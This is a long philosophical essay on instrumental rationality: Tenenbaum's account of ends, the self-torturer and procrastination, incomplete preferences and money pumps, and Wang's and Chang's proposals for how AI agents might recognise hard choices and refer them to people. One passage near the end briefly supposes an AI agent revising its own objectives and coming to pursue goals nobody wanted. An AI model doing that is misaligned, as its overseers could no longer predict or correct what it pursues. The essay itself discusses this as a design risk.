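Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, answers that not every description of an action works as "crossing the road" does. Someone hasn't been killing a man if the man doesn't die, and the woman wasn't frittering away her life if she later gets down to work. Ordinary speech seems to support him. A student who starts at ten and writes well until one o'clock can truthfully say that she didn't waste the morning, even if she seemed to be wasting it at half past nine.

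### Whether there is a last acceptable setting

A decision theorist will say that there must be a last setting at which the self-torturer may rationally stop, even if nobody can tell which one it is. Suppose each payment is worth 1 to her and the pain at setting *k* is worth −*k*²/500. The pain added by the first increase then subtracts only 0.002, but each increase subtracts slightly more than the one before.

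- Setting 250 is worth 250 − 125 = 125.
- Setting 1,000 is worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000.

Moving up to setting 250 gains her 0.002 and moving on to 251 loses her 0.002, so she should stop at 250 with $25 million. On this view, she was wrong to think that every step was worth taking.

Utility theory can also handle a cook who doesn't know the exact limit. Suppose she thinks her eggs will collapse at some point between ten and twenty minutes from now, with each minute equally likely. If the cake is worth 10 and each minute of radio 0.5, the eleventh minute carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. That is an expected loss of 1 for a gain of 0.5, so she should stop after ten minutes. Tenenbaum therefore needs the stronger claim that the agent's ends don't contain such a limit, or at least none that could guide her.

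His main argument uses a case with a single offer. Suppose a woman's back already hurts as much as setting 250. A company will pay her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of setting 251. She can't feel the difference, and she would like the money for a new kitchen. It seems absurd to call her irrational for accepting. Yet if 250 is the last acceptable setting, the decision theorist has to call her irrational, because she is choosing between the same two levels of pain, for the same sum, as the self-torturer at setting 250.

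The theorist might say that the money means more to the woman with the bad back because the self-torturer has $25 million by then and she doesn't. *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum's post on the Brains Blog, rules this out by supposing that they are equally rich. The detail about the kitchen no longer fits, since a woman with $25 million would already have one, but the offer still looks acceptable.

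A better reply is that the mistake would be tiny. On the numbers above, the extra pain is equivalent to losing $100,200 and the company pays her $100,000, so accepting leaves her $200 worse off. But this reply fails at higher settings. If her back hurt as much as setting 500, the same formula would equate the next increase with a loss of $200,200, and it is hard to believe that avoiding a change she can't feel is worth that much.

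But a thousand such changes lead from no pain to an agony that she would pay more than $100 million to escape. If the badness of the agony is the sum of the badness of the changes, some of them must be bad enough that she would pay more than $100,000 to avoid each one. Tenenbaum has to deny that the badness adds up in this way. In his theory, making money and living a fairly pain-free life are separate ends, and the series of offers threatens the pain-free life. A single unnoticeable change doesn't threaten it, so the woman with the bad back has no reason to refuse the money. If companies made her the same offer every week, she would be in the self-torturer's position and would be permitted to refuse.

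Tenenbaum also thinks that utility theorists have no grounds for requiring exact rates of exchange between a person's ends. They generally agree with David Hume that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Since their theory is supposed to allow any ends whatever, it should allow vague ones. Tenenbaum asks whether a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job is better than one in which he reads 3,181 and does his job slightly better. He has no answer, and it would be strange if rationality required him to find one.

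The self-torturer can stop by revising her ends. She may have begun by wanting as much money as possible and no pain at all. Once she sees from the offer that she can't have both, she has to revise at least one of them. She might settle for "a significant amount of money" and "no more than a little pain", and stop at any setting that gives her both. If she had revised her ends differently, she could rationally have stopped somewhere else.

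### Deciding in advance

Bratman's solution is that the self-torturer should decide beforehand to stop at, for instance, setting 25, and then keep to her decision. When she gets there, she can consider what would happen if she went on, and it seems that she would slide all the way to setting 1,000. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, reports that Tenenbaum asks why she should believe this, since she might well stop at 30.

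Mayr replies that a risk of sliding to the top is enough. The utility theorist's numbers support him. Stopping at 25 is worth 23.75 and stopping at 30 is worth 28.2, but if going past 25 brings even a 1 per cent chance of ending at 1,000, the expected value of aiming for 30 falls to about 17.9. Mayr adds that the self-torturer would not have needed a plan if she could rely on herself to stop in time.

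Tenenbaum thinks the theory of rationality doesn't need to treat intentions about the future as a separate state of mind with its own rules. On his view, someone who intends to paint a fence next week is already engaged in painting it, and the action happens to begin with a gap. He thinks Bratman's requirements on plans either follow from the two rules about actions or aren't genuine. In his Brains Blog post, Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that an account of rational action over time needs more than desires and preferences, but he doesn't think adding another state of mind, such as intention, fixes the problem.

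Brunero objects with the case of a swimmer who has decided to race tomorrow. The swimmer knows he must register online and that registration is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register. He is plainly incoherent, yet he has done nothing towards racing and perhaps never will. Brunero says that a gap needs some activity around it, just as the hole in a doughnut needs the doughnut. He proposes a small amendment to allow intentions, as well as actions, to serve as starting points.

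Tenenbaum answers that if the swimmer has turned down a party because of the race, he has already begun to pursue it. If he hasn't done that, the fault may lie in inconsistent beliefs, which is how Harman explained all incoherent plans. Tenenbaum doesn't accept that explanation in general, so it is awkward for him to use it here, and Brunero's amendment looks better. The amendment would make the theory less simple but wouldn't change its account of the self-torturer and the cake.

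### Where preferences come from

Someone whose only end is singing discovers marathon running. On her first training run she finds that she can't sing well while running or run well while singing. She must change one of her ends or both, but the theory doesn't determine how. She could give up running, or sing a lot and be a decent runner.

People often do have preferences, though, and Tenenbaum derives them from ends in three ways. First, an end may have better and worse versions. A person building a house should use bricks instead of straw, other things being equal, even if a straw house would be acceptable. Second, one option may serve every relevant end better than another does. Tenenbaum calls a preference for the better option a Pareto preference. If a hiker wants exercise, company and beautiful scenery, and one trail offers more of all three, he should take that trail. Third, people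 set priorities among their ends. Tenenbaum follows a Brazilian football team, but when his child is upset during a match he attends to the child, because he also has the end of putting his children first.

These preferences are local. An agent may rank building materials in detail without ranking a career against a friendship. Preferences are most complete for things that help with almost any end, such as money, where more is generally better. Utility theory is also most convincing for these things, and Tenenbaum is willing to borrow from it there.

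Paul (2023), in *Rational powers and inaction*, thinks the theory allows too much when ends conflict. A person with five commitments can sometimes do well enough at all of them, but sometimes she ought to drop one and instead lowers her standards until she is doing all five badly. This makes her ends compatible, so she breaks neither rule. Paul thinks she still fails to pursue her ends effectively, much as weak-willed people do.

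### Trying

During the pandemic Tenenbaum set out to travel from Toronto to Rio de Janeiro, and then realised that he didn't know whether he could get there and back. In his view, he could then no longer be travelling to Rio, but he could be trying to travel there, which is a different action. One way of trying is better than another if it is more likely to succeed, so a person should choose it, other things being equal. How much risk to accept for a larger gain depends on the person's priorities. Tenenbaum expects his theory to permit more attitudes to risk than the philosopher Lara Buchak's, which permits more than expected-utility theory does.

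This gives him an unusual answer to Allais. A person who takes the certain $2,400 *knows* that she will get the money. She is making money, whereas in each of the other three lotteries she is only trying to. Her attitude to risk applies to trying, so it doesn't determine how she should compare the certain sum with a gamble. She can therefore rationally prefer the certain prize in the first pair of lotteries and the riskier one in the second. Unlike the defence that counts regret as part of the outcome, this answer doesn't depend on how she would feel if she lost.

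The argument depends on a sharp distinction between knowing and trying. Mayr expects many theorists to see a continuum instead, because nobody is ever completely certain. If the "certain" $2,400 had a one-in-ten-million chance of not arriving, most people would surely make the same choice.

Brunero also attacks the distinction. Patty, the new head of a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only method she knows would work is blackmail, which she refuses to use, so she lobbies committees instead and hopes that this will work. She knowingly fails to take sufficient means to her end, yet she is not irrational. Tenenbaum can say that her end is now to *try* to get a hire, and that lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero finds this unnatural, since Patty would say that her end was to hire a logician, not just to try. If she succeeds, an observer would count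 the lobbying as part of getting the hire.

Tenenbaum compares an end to an order from a superior. If a superior ordered Patty to get a hire, she would have to explain that she couldn't guarantee one, and a reasonable superior would then tell her to try her best. People seem to treat most of their ambitions this way.

A second version of the Patty example is harder for the theory. The mathematics department has offered her one of its posts, and she only has to walk over and collect the paperwork. She has a phobia of the mathematics building, so she stays away and lobbies the committees instead. If unwillingness alone can change her end from getting a hire to trying to get one, she isn't irrational under the theory either. Brunero concludes that she needs a good reason for being unwilling, which the two rules don't require. Tenenbaum accepts the result if the visit would be so unpleasant that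 she has adopted the end of avoiding the building. But she may instead be acting against her own judgement of what she should do, and he admits misgivings about how his theory handles that case.

Paul argues that people who are really trying hold themselves to the standard of succeeding. A runner who is trying to complete a marathon stays in the night before, even though going to an all-night party is compatible with trying. Tenenbaum can answer that staying in is a better way of trying because it makes success more likely. This answer works if the runner doesn't care about the party. But if seeing her friends is also one of her ends, his theory requires her to have a priority between the two ends, and she may not have one.

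### Good enough

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Its defenders usually say people satisfice because they have too little time or brainpower to maximise. Tenenbaum thinks satisficing would be rational for a perfect reasoner too. A cook who wants to bake a cake and listen to the radio has no best combination of the two, because the cook could always have listened for one more millisecond.

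Tenenbaum's example of ordinary rational life is a commuter who daydreams on the subway and arrives at work. At any moment he could have marked a student's paper, read a book or considered moving to a better seat. If one of these had higher utility than daydreaming, then by the standards of decision theory he fell short of ideal rationality, though a theorist would excuse this as human. Tenenbaum thinks there is nothing to excuse, because the man was riding the subway to get to work and he got there. A utility theorist could assign daydreaming a high value, but the commuter need never have compared it with anything else.

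Andreou accepts a qualified form of satisficing. When no option is best because there is always a slightly better one, she says that a rational agent should pick from the highest category available, such as "excellent" or "fair", which may be above or below what we would ordinarily call satisfactory. Tenenbaum agrees that such categories apply to meals. He considers the food at his local taqueria pretty good and hears that a restaurant in Copenhagen is superb. But he doubts that anything makes a combination of money and pain excellent overall, unless it is the strength of the person's desires, which he thinks has no place in the theory.

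He suspects that they may differ in little more than wording. They do seem to disagree about a self-torturer who revises her ends to "some money" and "hardly any pain" and stops after the first payment. She has achieved both ends, but if she would rate that result as fair and the result at setting 30 as excellent, Andreou can say that she stopped too soon.

The other qualification concerns waste. Suppose a man swaps his piano for a boat that he can't rank against it, and later swaps the boat for a piano slightly worse than his old one. The new piano may be good enough, but he has given something up for no gain. Andreou counts this as a mistake even when the loss is small. Tenenbaum's theory objects to such changes only if they go too far, and Andreou's verdict seems closer to what most people would say.

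### The virtue of practical judgment

Two cowards go in search of the Holy Grail and learn that a terrifying rabbit guards the way. One keeps the Grail as her end but never gets past the rabbit, so she breaks the rule about sufficient means. The other decides she doesn't want the Grail and goes home. She breaks no rule, but Tenenbaum says she still falls short of ideal rationality, because her cowardice limits the ends she can pursue. He calls courage an instrumental virtue, a quality that makes a person better at pursuing whatever ends she has.

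Paul points out that such limits can be useful, since cowardice might keep someone from giving in to bad temptations. Tenenbaum replies that he can't write legibly with a fountain pen because he holds pens in an odd way. This inability might save his life if he were allergic to ink pots, but it would still be a limitation on his writing.

Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, develops the point with the example of Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers every request with "I would prefer not to" and eventually gives up all his ends. If restricting one's ends is a defect, Bartleby is as defective as the coward. But then instrumental rationality would require people to have ends, when it was supposed to leave open whether they have any. Tenenbaum could reply that Bartleby is able to pursue ends and chooses not to, whereas the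 coward knows that her nerve would fail. It isn't obvious that the story fits this description of Bartleby.

The virtue most closely tied to the self-torturer is practical judgment, the ability to pursue an indeterminate end over a long period when nothing determines which steps to take or when. A novelist can take today off and still write her novel, and the same will be true tomorrow. A perfectly rational novelist would write on enough days without a policy, but most people need one, such as 2,000 words a week or, more strictly, 300 words a day. A strict policy makes it easier to avoid falling behind, but a novelist who never leaves the house on Wednesdays between nine and seven will miss whatever happens then. Tenenbaum calls needing very strict policies the vice of inflexibility, and failing to take enough steps even with a policy the vice of procrastination.

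Ann preferred the second beer because of the way she discounted the future. The novelist, however, could value next year as much as today and still put off her book, because one day off really makes no difference.

Mayr doubts that "do enough" can guide anyone. In his example, he wants to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday, and whenever he wonders whether to read or swim, Tenenbaum's theory permits both. Tenenbaum replies with the example of a skydiver at the open door of a plane. She may take a moment to collect herself, but she has to jump before the instructor closes the door. "Soon enough" is all the guidance she can have, because no theory could tell her exactly when to jump.

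Mayr describes a harder case, in which a writer spends his first weeks watching football, then adopts a schedule and produces a decent book. Tenenbaum says that the writer was rational throughout with respect to the book, because he wrote it, and not by luck. Mayr finds it more natural to say that the writer was irrational at first and then corrected himself. During those first weeks, the writer didn't know that he would find a schedule that worked, so he couldn't have known whether he was following the rule. A rule doesn't seem to guide people if they can tell only afterwards whether they followed it.

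Tenenbaum replies that once the writer expects to go on wasting time, the rule itself requires him to adopt a stricter policy, because without one he isn't taking sufficient means. This is right, but it makes his rationality in the early weeks depend on what he could expect of himself at the time, which is nearly what Mayr wanted. Paul adds that people who allow themselves occasional lapses tend to have too many, so the best way to succeed may be to treat every lapse as a mistake, even if it isn't one.

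Haase questions whether procrastination is always a failure. People put off work to get ideas, to express anger at a deadline, or because an unfinished paper could still turn out to be brilliant. Someone may also write partly for the pleasure of having something to work on, in which case carrying on without aiming to finish in time needn't be irrational. Tenenbaum could accept this and still hold that the many procrastinators who meant to finish are irrational.

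## Sartre's student: choosing between options that cannot be ranked

In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who, during the German occupation of France, wanted both to join the Free French in England and to stay with his mother, but could do only one. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. But his mother, whose husband leaned towards collaborating with the Germans, lived only for her remaining son. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left he might get stuck in Spain on the way or spend the war filling in forms. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

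Expected-utility theory can deal with the risk of getting stuck in Spain. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, therefore supposes that the student knows exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. The choice still seems hard, because he has to weigh two very different kinds of value and has no rule for doing so.

### The small-improvement test

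Even if the student prefers neither option, joining and staying are probably not equally good to him. A utility theorist would say that he is indifferent, so both have the same utility, perhaps 50. If a friend then offered him a place on a slightly safer boat, joining would become a little better, say 51, and he ought to prefer it to staying. But he would probably be as torn as before.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. It distinguishes two ways of having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent, whereas the student would still have no preference after a small change to either option. Completeness allows only a preference or indifference, so the student's preferences violate it.

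No utility function can represent such an agent's preferences. In an example from *Why Not Subagents?*, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant having equal utilities, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

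Incomparability holds between options, not between kinds of value. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may be indifferent between a bag of three apples and four oranges and a bag of one apple and seven oranges. Another shopper may find the same two bags incomparable.

### Whether he just doesn't know

According to a minority view called epistemicism, one of the options is better, or they are exactly equal, and the student doesn't know which of these is true. This explains the test quite well, because someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher still won't be able to tell after a climber adds a stone to one of them.

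However, utility theory also applies to people who don't know which option is better. Suppose the student thinks that joining instead of staying is as likely to bring a gain of any given size as a loss of the same size. The two options then have the same expected value, so the safer boat should make him prefer joining. Ignorance can therefore explain why he can't say which option is better, but not why he still has no preference with the safer boat, unless he is also unsure of his own estimates.

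In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) looks for a case that leaves no room for ignorance. She imagines someone comparing the taste of a jasmine tea with that of a rooibos. The drinker is the authority on which tastes better to her now. She may judge that neither tastes better, and might still think so if the jasmine were slightly tastier. But people can be wrong even about how things taste to them, and the drinker may be missing a difference. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three.

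Others, including Broome, think the difficulty is a kind of vagueness, as when it is unclear whether an odd-looking vehicle counts as a bus. Chang answers that we can stipulate what counts as a bus, but we couldn't choose a foster home for a child by stipulating what "best interests" means. That seems right about foster homes, but some vague questions are just as serious. For example, it can be vague whether a patient has died, and nobody should settle that arbitrarily.

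None of these replies is decisive. But a utility theorist who thinks rationality requires complete preferences has a stronger argument than epistemicism, because that argument applies even if the student really does lack a preference.

### Trading an egg for an album

The argument is a money pump like the one used against circular preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this version to Chang and illustrates incomplete preferences with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The same two items illustrate the pump well.

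Suppose a woman owns the egg and a dealer has her album. She prefers neither to the other, and adding or subtracting $100 wouldn't change that. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with $100 less A-minus. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either.

1. The dealer offers her the album for the egg. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept.
2. He then offers to return the egg for the album and $100. She doesn't prefer the album to A-minus, so she may accept this too.

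She now has the egg and is $100 poorer, although she knew about both offers from the start and could have kept the egg for nothing.

Gustafsson agrees that nothing forces her to accept either offer, but argues that she was wrong to take the first. Making both trades is irrational, and he thinks a series of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices is, provided that the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. The second trade isn't irrational, because by then she can no longer keep the egg for free and should consider only what she can still get. So the mistake must be the first trade. Whether it is a mistake can't depend on what she does afterwards, so she should refuse it even if she would then have kept the album. Refusing is also cautious, since accepting might leave her worse off than keeping the egg and could not lead to anything she prefers to it.

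If she is this cautious, she escapes the first dealer. But Gustafsson shows that a second dealer can take her money by announcing four offers, to be made in order until she accepts one:

1. She pays $100 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $200 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and also pays $100.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for nothing. She decides about the first offer by working backwards from the last. At the fourth, she can't rank keeping the egg against paying $100 for the album, so she might do either. At the third, refusing might lead her to pay $100 for the album and couldn't get her anything she prefers to having it free, so she cautiously accepts. At the second, refusing would therefore get her the free album, and she might choose either that or paying $200 for the egg. At the first, refusing might lead her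 to pay $200 for the egg and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to paying $100 for it, so she pays the $100.

Unlike the first dealer's scheme, this one leaves her no choice at the crucial step if she reasons as Gustafsson says she should. She could refuse four times without acting against any of her preferences, and each refusal is in her control. Gustafsson has to answer that she can't count on refusing the fourth offer, since accepting it would by then be rational.

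Gustafsson thinks completeness requires only that people be disposed to rank any two options if they compare them, as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it hasn't stored. That makes the axiom less demanding, but it doesn't help the student, who has compared his options at length without ranking them.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley proposes never choosing an option that is worse, by one's own preferences, than one already turned down. The woman may give up the egg for the album, but she may not then take the egg with $100 less. The rule also stops the second dealer. Once she has refused to pay $100 for the egg, she won't pay $200 for it, and once she has refused the album for free, she won't pay $100 for it. She ends up with the egg or the album without paying anything.

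The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose it ruled out A-minus when the only other option left was even worse. Then everything she could reach by giving up the egg would have been worse than the egg. She would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse than it could have had, although researchers often claim otherwise when discussing AI. The representation theorems assume completeness and do not concern exploitation, and money-pump arguments rely on disputable premises, such as the premise that past refusals don't matter. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does.

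The drawback of the rule is that what a person may choose depends on her past. Suppose two women each have an album and can swap it for an egg by paying $100. One gave up the same egg yesterday, and the other inherited the album. They have the same preferences and the same options, but the rule forbids only the first woman from trading. Gustafsson considers this the same mistake as sitting through a bad film because you have paid for the ticket.

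The comparison is a little unfair, because the filmgoer does something she would rather not do, whereas the first woman has no preference between the album and the egg with $100 less, so she loses nothing by basing her decision on the past. This also makes the rule easier to accept than resolute choice, which would require Kavka's millionaire to drink a toxin when she would much rather not. The first woman's case is closer to that of Bratman's traveller, whose decision to take the cab stops him from wavering between the cab and the bus.

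Chance creates another difficulty. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the woman gets the egg or the album, and she can then pay $100 to swap it for the other. Whichever she gets, she doesn't prefer keeping it to paying for the swap. But if she would pay in both cases, she has the same even chance of ending up with the egg or the album as if she never paid, and she is $100 poorer. The rule doesn't clearly forbid this, because the egg with $100 less is not worse than the album she turned down.

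She can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans before the coin lands. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires completeness and proposes a rule called Strong Maximality for choosing with incomplete preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the idea to choices over time with Dynamic Strong Maximality, on which an agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable at the time. Petersen wants the agent to be protected from dealers who can force a loss, and also never to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain.

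One critic, commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, objects that this only moves the problem to the start, because an agent that picks a complete plan has already settled the questions its preferences left open. The objection is partly right. Once the woman has given up the egg and refused to buy it back for $100, she behaves like someone who always preferred the album to the cheaper deal, and an observer could assign utilities to match. But the observer couldn't have used those utilities to predict her choice, because her preferences allowed either option. The money pump shows that an agent with incomplete preferences needs a memory or a plan, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a utility function.

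### Picking, expressing and committing

The student still has to do something. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) argues that the small-improvement test needn't reveal any problem for rational choice. If nothing is better than joining and nothing is better than staying, he could rationally do either.

Sartre's student could toss a coin. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. But it would be unfitting for the student. Chang holds that in such cases how the options compare never makes it permissible to toss a coin, though someone in a hurry may have a separate reason to do so. This seems too strict for holidays. A utility theorist who treats the student as indifferent has no ground for saying that a coin suits the holiday choice but not his, unless she counts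 the shame of tossing it as part of the outcome.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson can explain what would be wrong with deciding by coin toss. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They love their families, respect strangers, admire works of art and use tools. On her account, acting rationally means acting in ways that adequately express these attitudes, which doesn't require ranking everything people care about on a single scale.

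If the student tossed a coin, his mother could fairly complain that this is no way to treat someone he loves. He could also ask whether he can leave in a way that still expresses his love, perhaps by finding someone to live with her and writing whenever he can. This question is more helpful than asking how many units of her happiness equal one day of fighting. But this account may not settle his decision, because staying would express his love for his mother, leaving would express his loyalty to his brother and his country, and he might find a decent way of doing either.

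Chang thinks Sartre's student can settle the choice himself. She says his options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Each is better in some respects, and they are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. She doesn't call them incomparable, because she takes that word to mean that no rational choice between them is possible. When options are on a par, a person can commit himself to some feature of one of them. On her view this commitment can itself create value, so that option may become better for him than the other.

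One of her examples is a woman choosing among three possible partners, Tom, Dick and Harry. If the woman commits to Harry, she gains reasons to build a life with him, and an evening in a bar with strangers loses some of its appeal. She might instead drift into living with Harry, choosing him for good reasons but without committing to him. Harry is then still on a par with the other two, and she will react differently if Tom smiles at her at a party than she would if she had committed to Harry.

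This looks like bootstrapping, which Bratman was anxious to avoid. Chang can answer that commitment creates reasons only when the options are already on a par, and Terror Bomber's raid is not on a par with leaving the school alone. She still claims more than Bratman, who denies that deciding on an option makes it any better.

It is harder to see how committing differs from picking. Chang accepts that there may be reasons to commit to one thing and not another, but says they can't guide the commitment. In that case the student can't explain why he committed to his mother any better than he could explain how a coin fell. The difference comes afterwards. If he has committed, he now prefers to stay, and he won't reconsider for a slightly safer boat. Similarly, if the woman with the album has committed to it, she prefers it to the egg with $100 less and will turn down the dealer without any special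 rule. If she drifted into taking it, she still needs such a rule.

A utility theorist can accept all of this by saying that the student's preferences changed, and that her theory covers only what to do with the preferences one has. This is consistent, but it leaves out the part of the choice that the student found difficult.

### Why optimisers don't find choices hard

In a 2026 conference paper, Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, meaning choices between incomparable options, and couldn't resolve them if they did. He calls these the Identification Problem and the Resolution Problem.

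An agent with several objectives usually combines them into one number. A self-driving car scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. For any two paths, either one total is better or the totals are equal, so the car never treats two paths as incomparable.

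The other common method is to find the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and compared them by total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They could reject any policy that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

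Wang points out that options on a Pareto front aren't always incomparable, since many choices between them are easy. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the front if preventing the Holocaust means going without the cake. The front also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. The two bags of apples and oranges are both on it, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or can't rank them.

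Language models will readily say that the student's choice is hard and explain why, but Wang argues that this doesn't make them an exception. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona, he says, is playing the part of a decision-maker and doesn't itself want good seafood or a cheap flight. If its probabilities are split evenly between two answers, that could be due to uncertainty or to equality. Methods that train a model on written principles don't help either, he argues, because they fix the trade-offs during training.

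He is probably right that describing a hard choice isn't the same as facing one. But his claim that behaviour alone can't show that a model finds options incomparable is slightly too strong, because the small-improvement test is partly a test of behaviour. If a model is split evenly between two plans and remains so when one of them gets slightly better, it isn't treating them as equal. Uncertainty could produce the same pattern, though it could in people too.

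### What goes wrong, and a jury of models

Wang doesn't think AI agents are defective just because they differ from people. Ordinary computer programs have made decisions for us for decades, though no decision is hard for them. He has three narrower worries.

One is that the problem blocks many ways of aligning AI with human values. Suppose all ethicists agreed on which values matter and that no exact weights for fairness and efficiency are correct. An agent that needs exact weights couldn't match what they believe. He objects in the same way to having AI systems follow the norms of their roles, since those norms can also leave options unranked.

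He also expects people to distrust such agents, just as we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. The comparison is less convincing for a machine, because people don't expect machines such as satnavs to struggle over a choice.

The last worry is that a system trained on records of human choices will infer preferences where there were none. Someone who picks Lisbon may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she came to prefer it, and the record is the same in all three cases. Adding "incomparable" as a survey answer would help only if people could tell it apart from "equal" and "not sure", and Wang doubts that they can.

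Wang's proposed solution draws on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who suggest that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a torn person to a jury whose members rank the options differently. Wang imagines an agent with several scoring models that have slightly different weights. If every model gives the same option the higher score, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard.

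Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cheapness and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. One model weights cheapness at 0.55 and architecture at 0.45, and the other reverses these weights.

| Option | Model favouring cheapness | Model favouring architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6.65 | 6.35 |
| Barcelona | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (8.2) | 6.76 | 6.44 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper (9) | 7.20 | 6.80 |

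The two models rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, and they still do when Lisbon gets slightly cheaper, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. When Lisbon is much cheaper, both models rank it first. A single model with equal weights would have given the two cities the same score at their original prices, and the slightest discount on Lisbon would have put it ahead.

Every member of the ensemble is an optimiser, so the problem is having only one ranking, not optimising itself. Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Somebody also still has to decide which weights are permissible. On these numbers, the choice stops being hard once Lisbon's cheapness score passes about 8.67. Justifying that exact cutoff is no easier than naming the last setting at which the self-torturer may stop.

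The first dealer could also exploit this agent. Both models rank Lisbon above Lisbon at a slightly higher price, but one ranks Barcelona above both options and the other ranks it below both. If the agent chose at random whenever the rankings conflicted, a quarter of the time it would swap Lisbon for Barcelona and then Barcelona for the more expensive Lisbon. To avoid this, it would need Thornley's rule or something similar, which would require a record of the options it had turned down.

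### Changing one's own objectives

An agent that identifies a choice as hard still has to resolve it. For Wang, this means forming a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. Sartre's student could do this by reconsidering what matters to him, and would become a somewhat different person. Wang argues that an AI agent can't, because it can't change its own objectives. Some systems do modify their reward functions, but only under learning rules that people designed for their own purposes.

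People don't design the processes by which they change their minds either. Wang grants that their surroundings influence them, but says the difference is that they aren't usually serving anyone else's purposes. This makes people more independent, but it doesn't obviously settle whether a change of objectives came from deliberation. A soldier can deliberate about his priorities even if the army trained him to do so for its own ends.

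It may be better if AI agents can't do this. An agent that can revise its objectives might come to pursue ones that nobody wanted, and would be harder to understand. Some trade-offs between values should perhaps be left to people in any case. But in some situations, such as driving, there is no time to consult a person, and choosing at random may be inappropriate. Wang adds that randomising partly releases an agent from responsibility, so if we ever hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they will have to be able to resolve them. He admits that this is a big "if". It is also doubtful that randomising reduces even a person's responsibility, since the student's mother could still blame him for tossing a coin.

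### Handing the choice back to people

Chang would have AI systems leave hard choices to people. She says a system comparing two options now has three acceptable outputs: choose the first, choose the second, or toss a coin. She wants to add a fourth, in which the system reports that the choice is hard and waits for someone to respond.

In her example, a hiring system finds that two candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun is more productive, and Bing is the more creative team member. The hiring committee reads their files and commits the firm to productivity. The system then gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and keeps that weight for later candidates. If the committee drifts towards Arun without committing, the system records the choice but still treats similar pairs as hard.

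Chang argues that the system must wait for the committee to actually commit, even if it could predict the commitment perfectly. Until then, the committee has not given productivity any extra importance, so acting on the prediction would misrepresent the committee's values. The system might, for example, rank a later candidate first for being slightly more productive when the committee would have found the choice hard. Chang's argument follows from her view that commitments create value. Someone who thinks commitments only reveal what people already cared about would see less reason to wait.

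She also thinks designers are wrong to replace values with measurable stand-ins, as Amazon did when it built a recruiting program that looked for people like its past successful employees. Most of those employees were men, and the program marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. She would instead have systems work with judgements about whether a candidate is creative or loyal, and would build a separate small system for each kind of choice in which the same values matter. Engineers are working on versions of the model, using mathematics by the philosopher Kit Fine that represents approximate differences in value between options, though she admits that the difficulties are great.

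Wang objects that Chang, in an earlier chapter, doesn't specify which kind of AI it concerns, doesn't consider that language models can discuss hard choices, and doesn't explain why machines need to recognise hard choices when we never asked this of older programs. He also complains that the chapter offers no constructive proposal, though the 2025 draft does. Finally, he objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, which no existing AI system responds to. A car that always slows down for pedestrians behaves as a good driver would, but in his view it isn't acting for the driver's reason.

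That objection matters less to the hiring system than he suggests, since the committee responds and the system only has to detect when to refer a choice to it. An ensemble like Wang's could do this. Chang also says the mathematics might be useful even if her account of parity is wrong.

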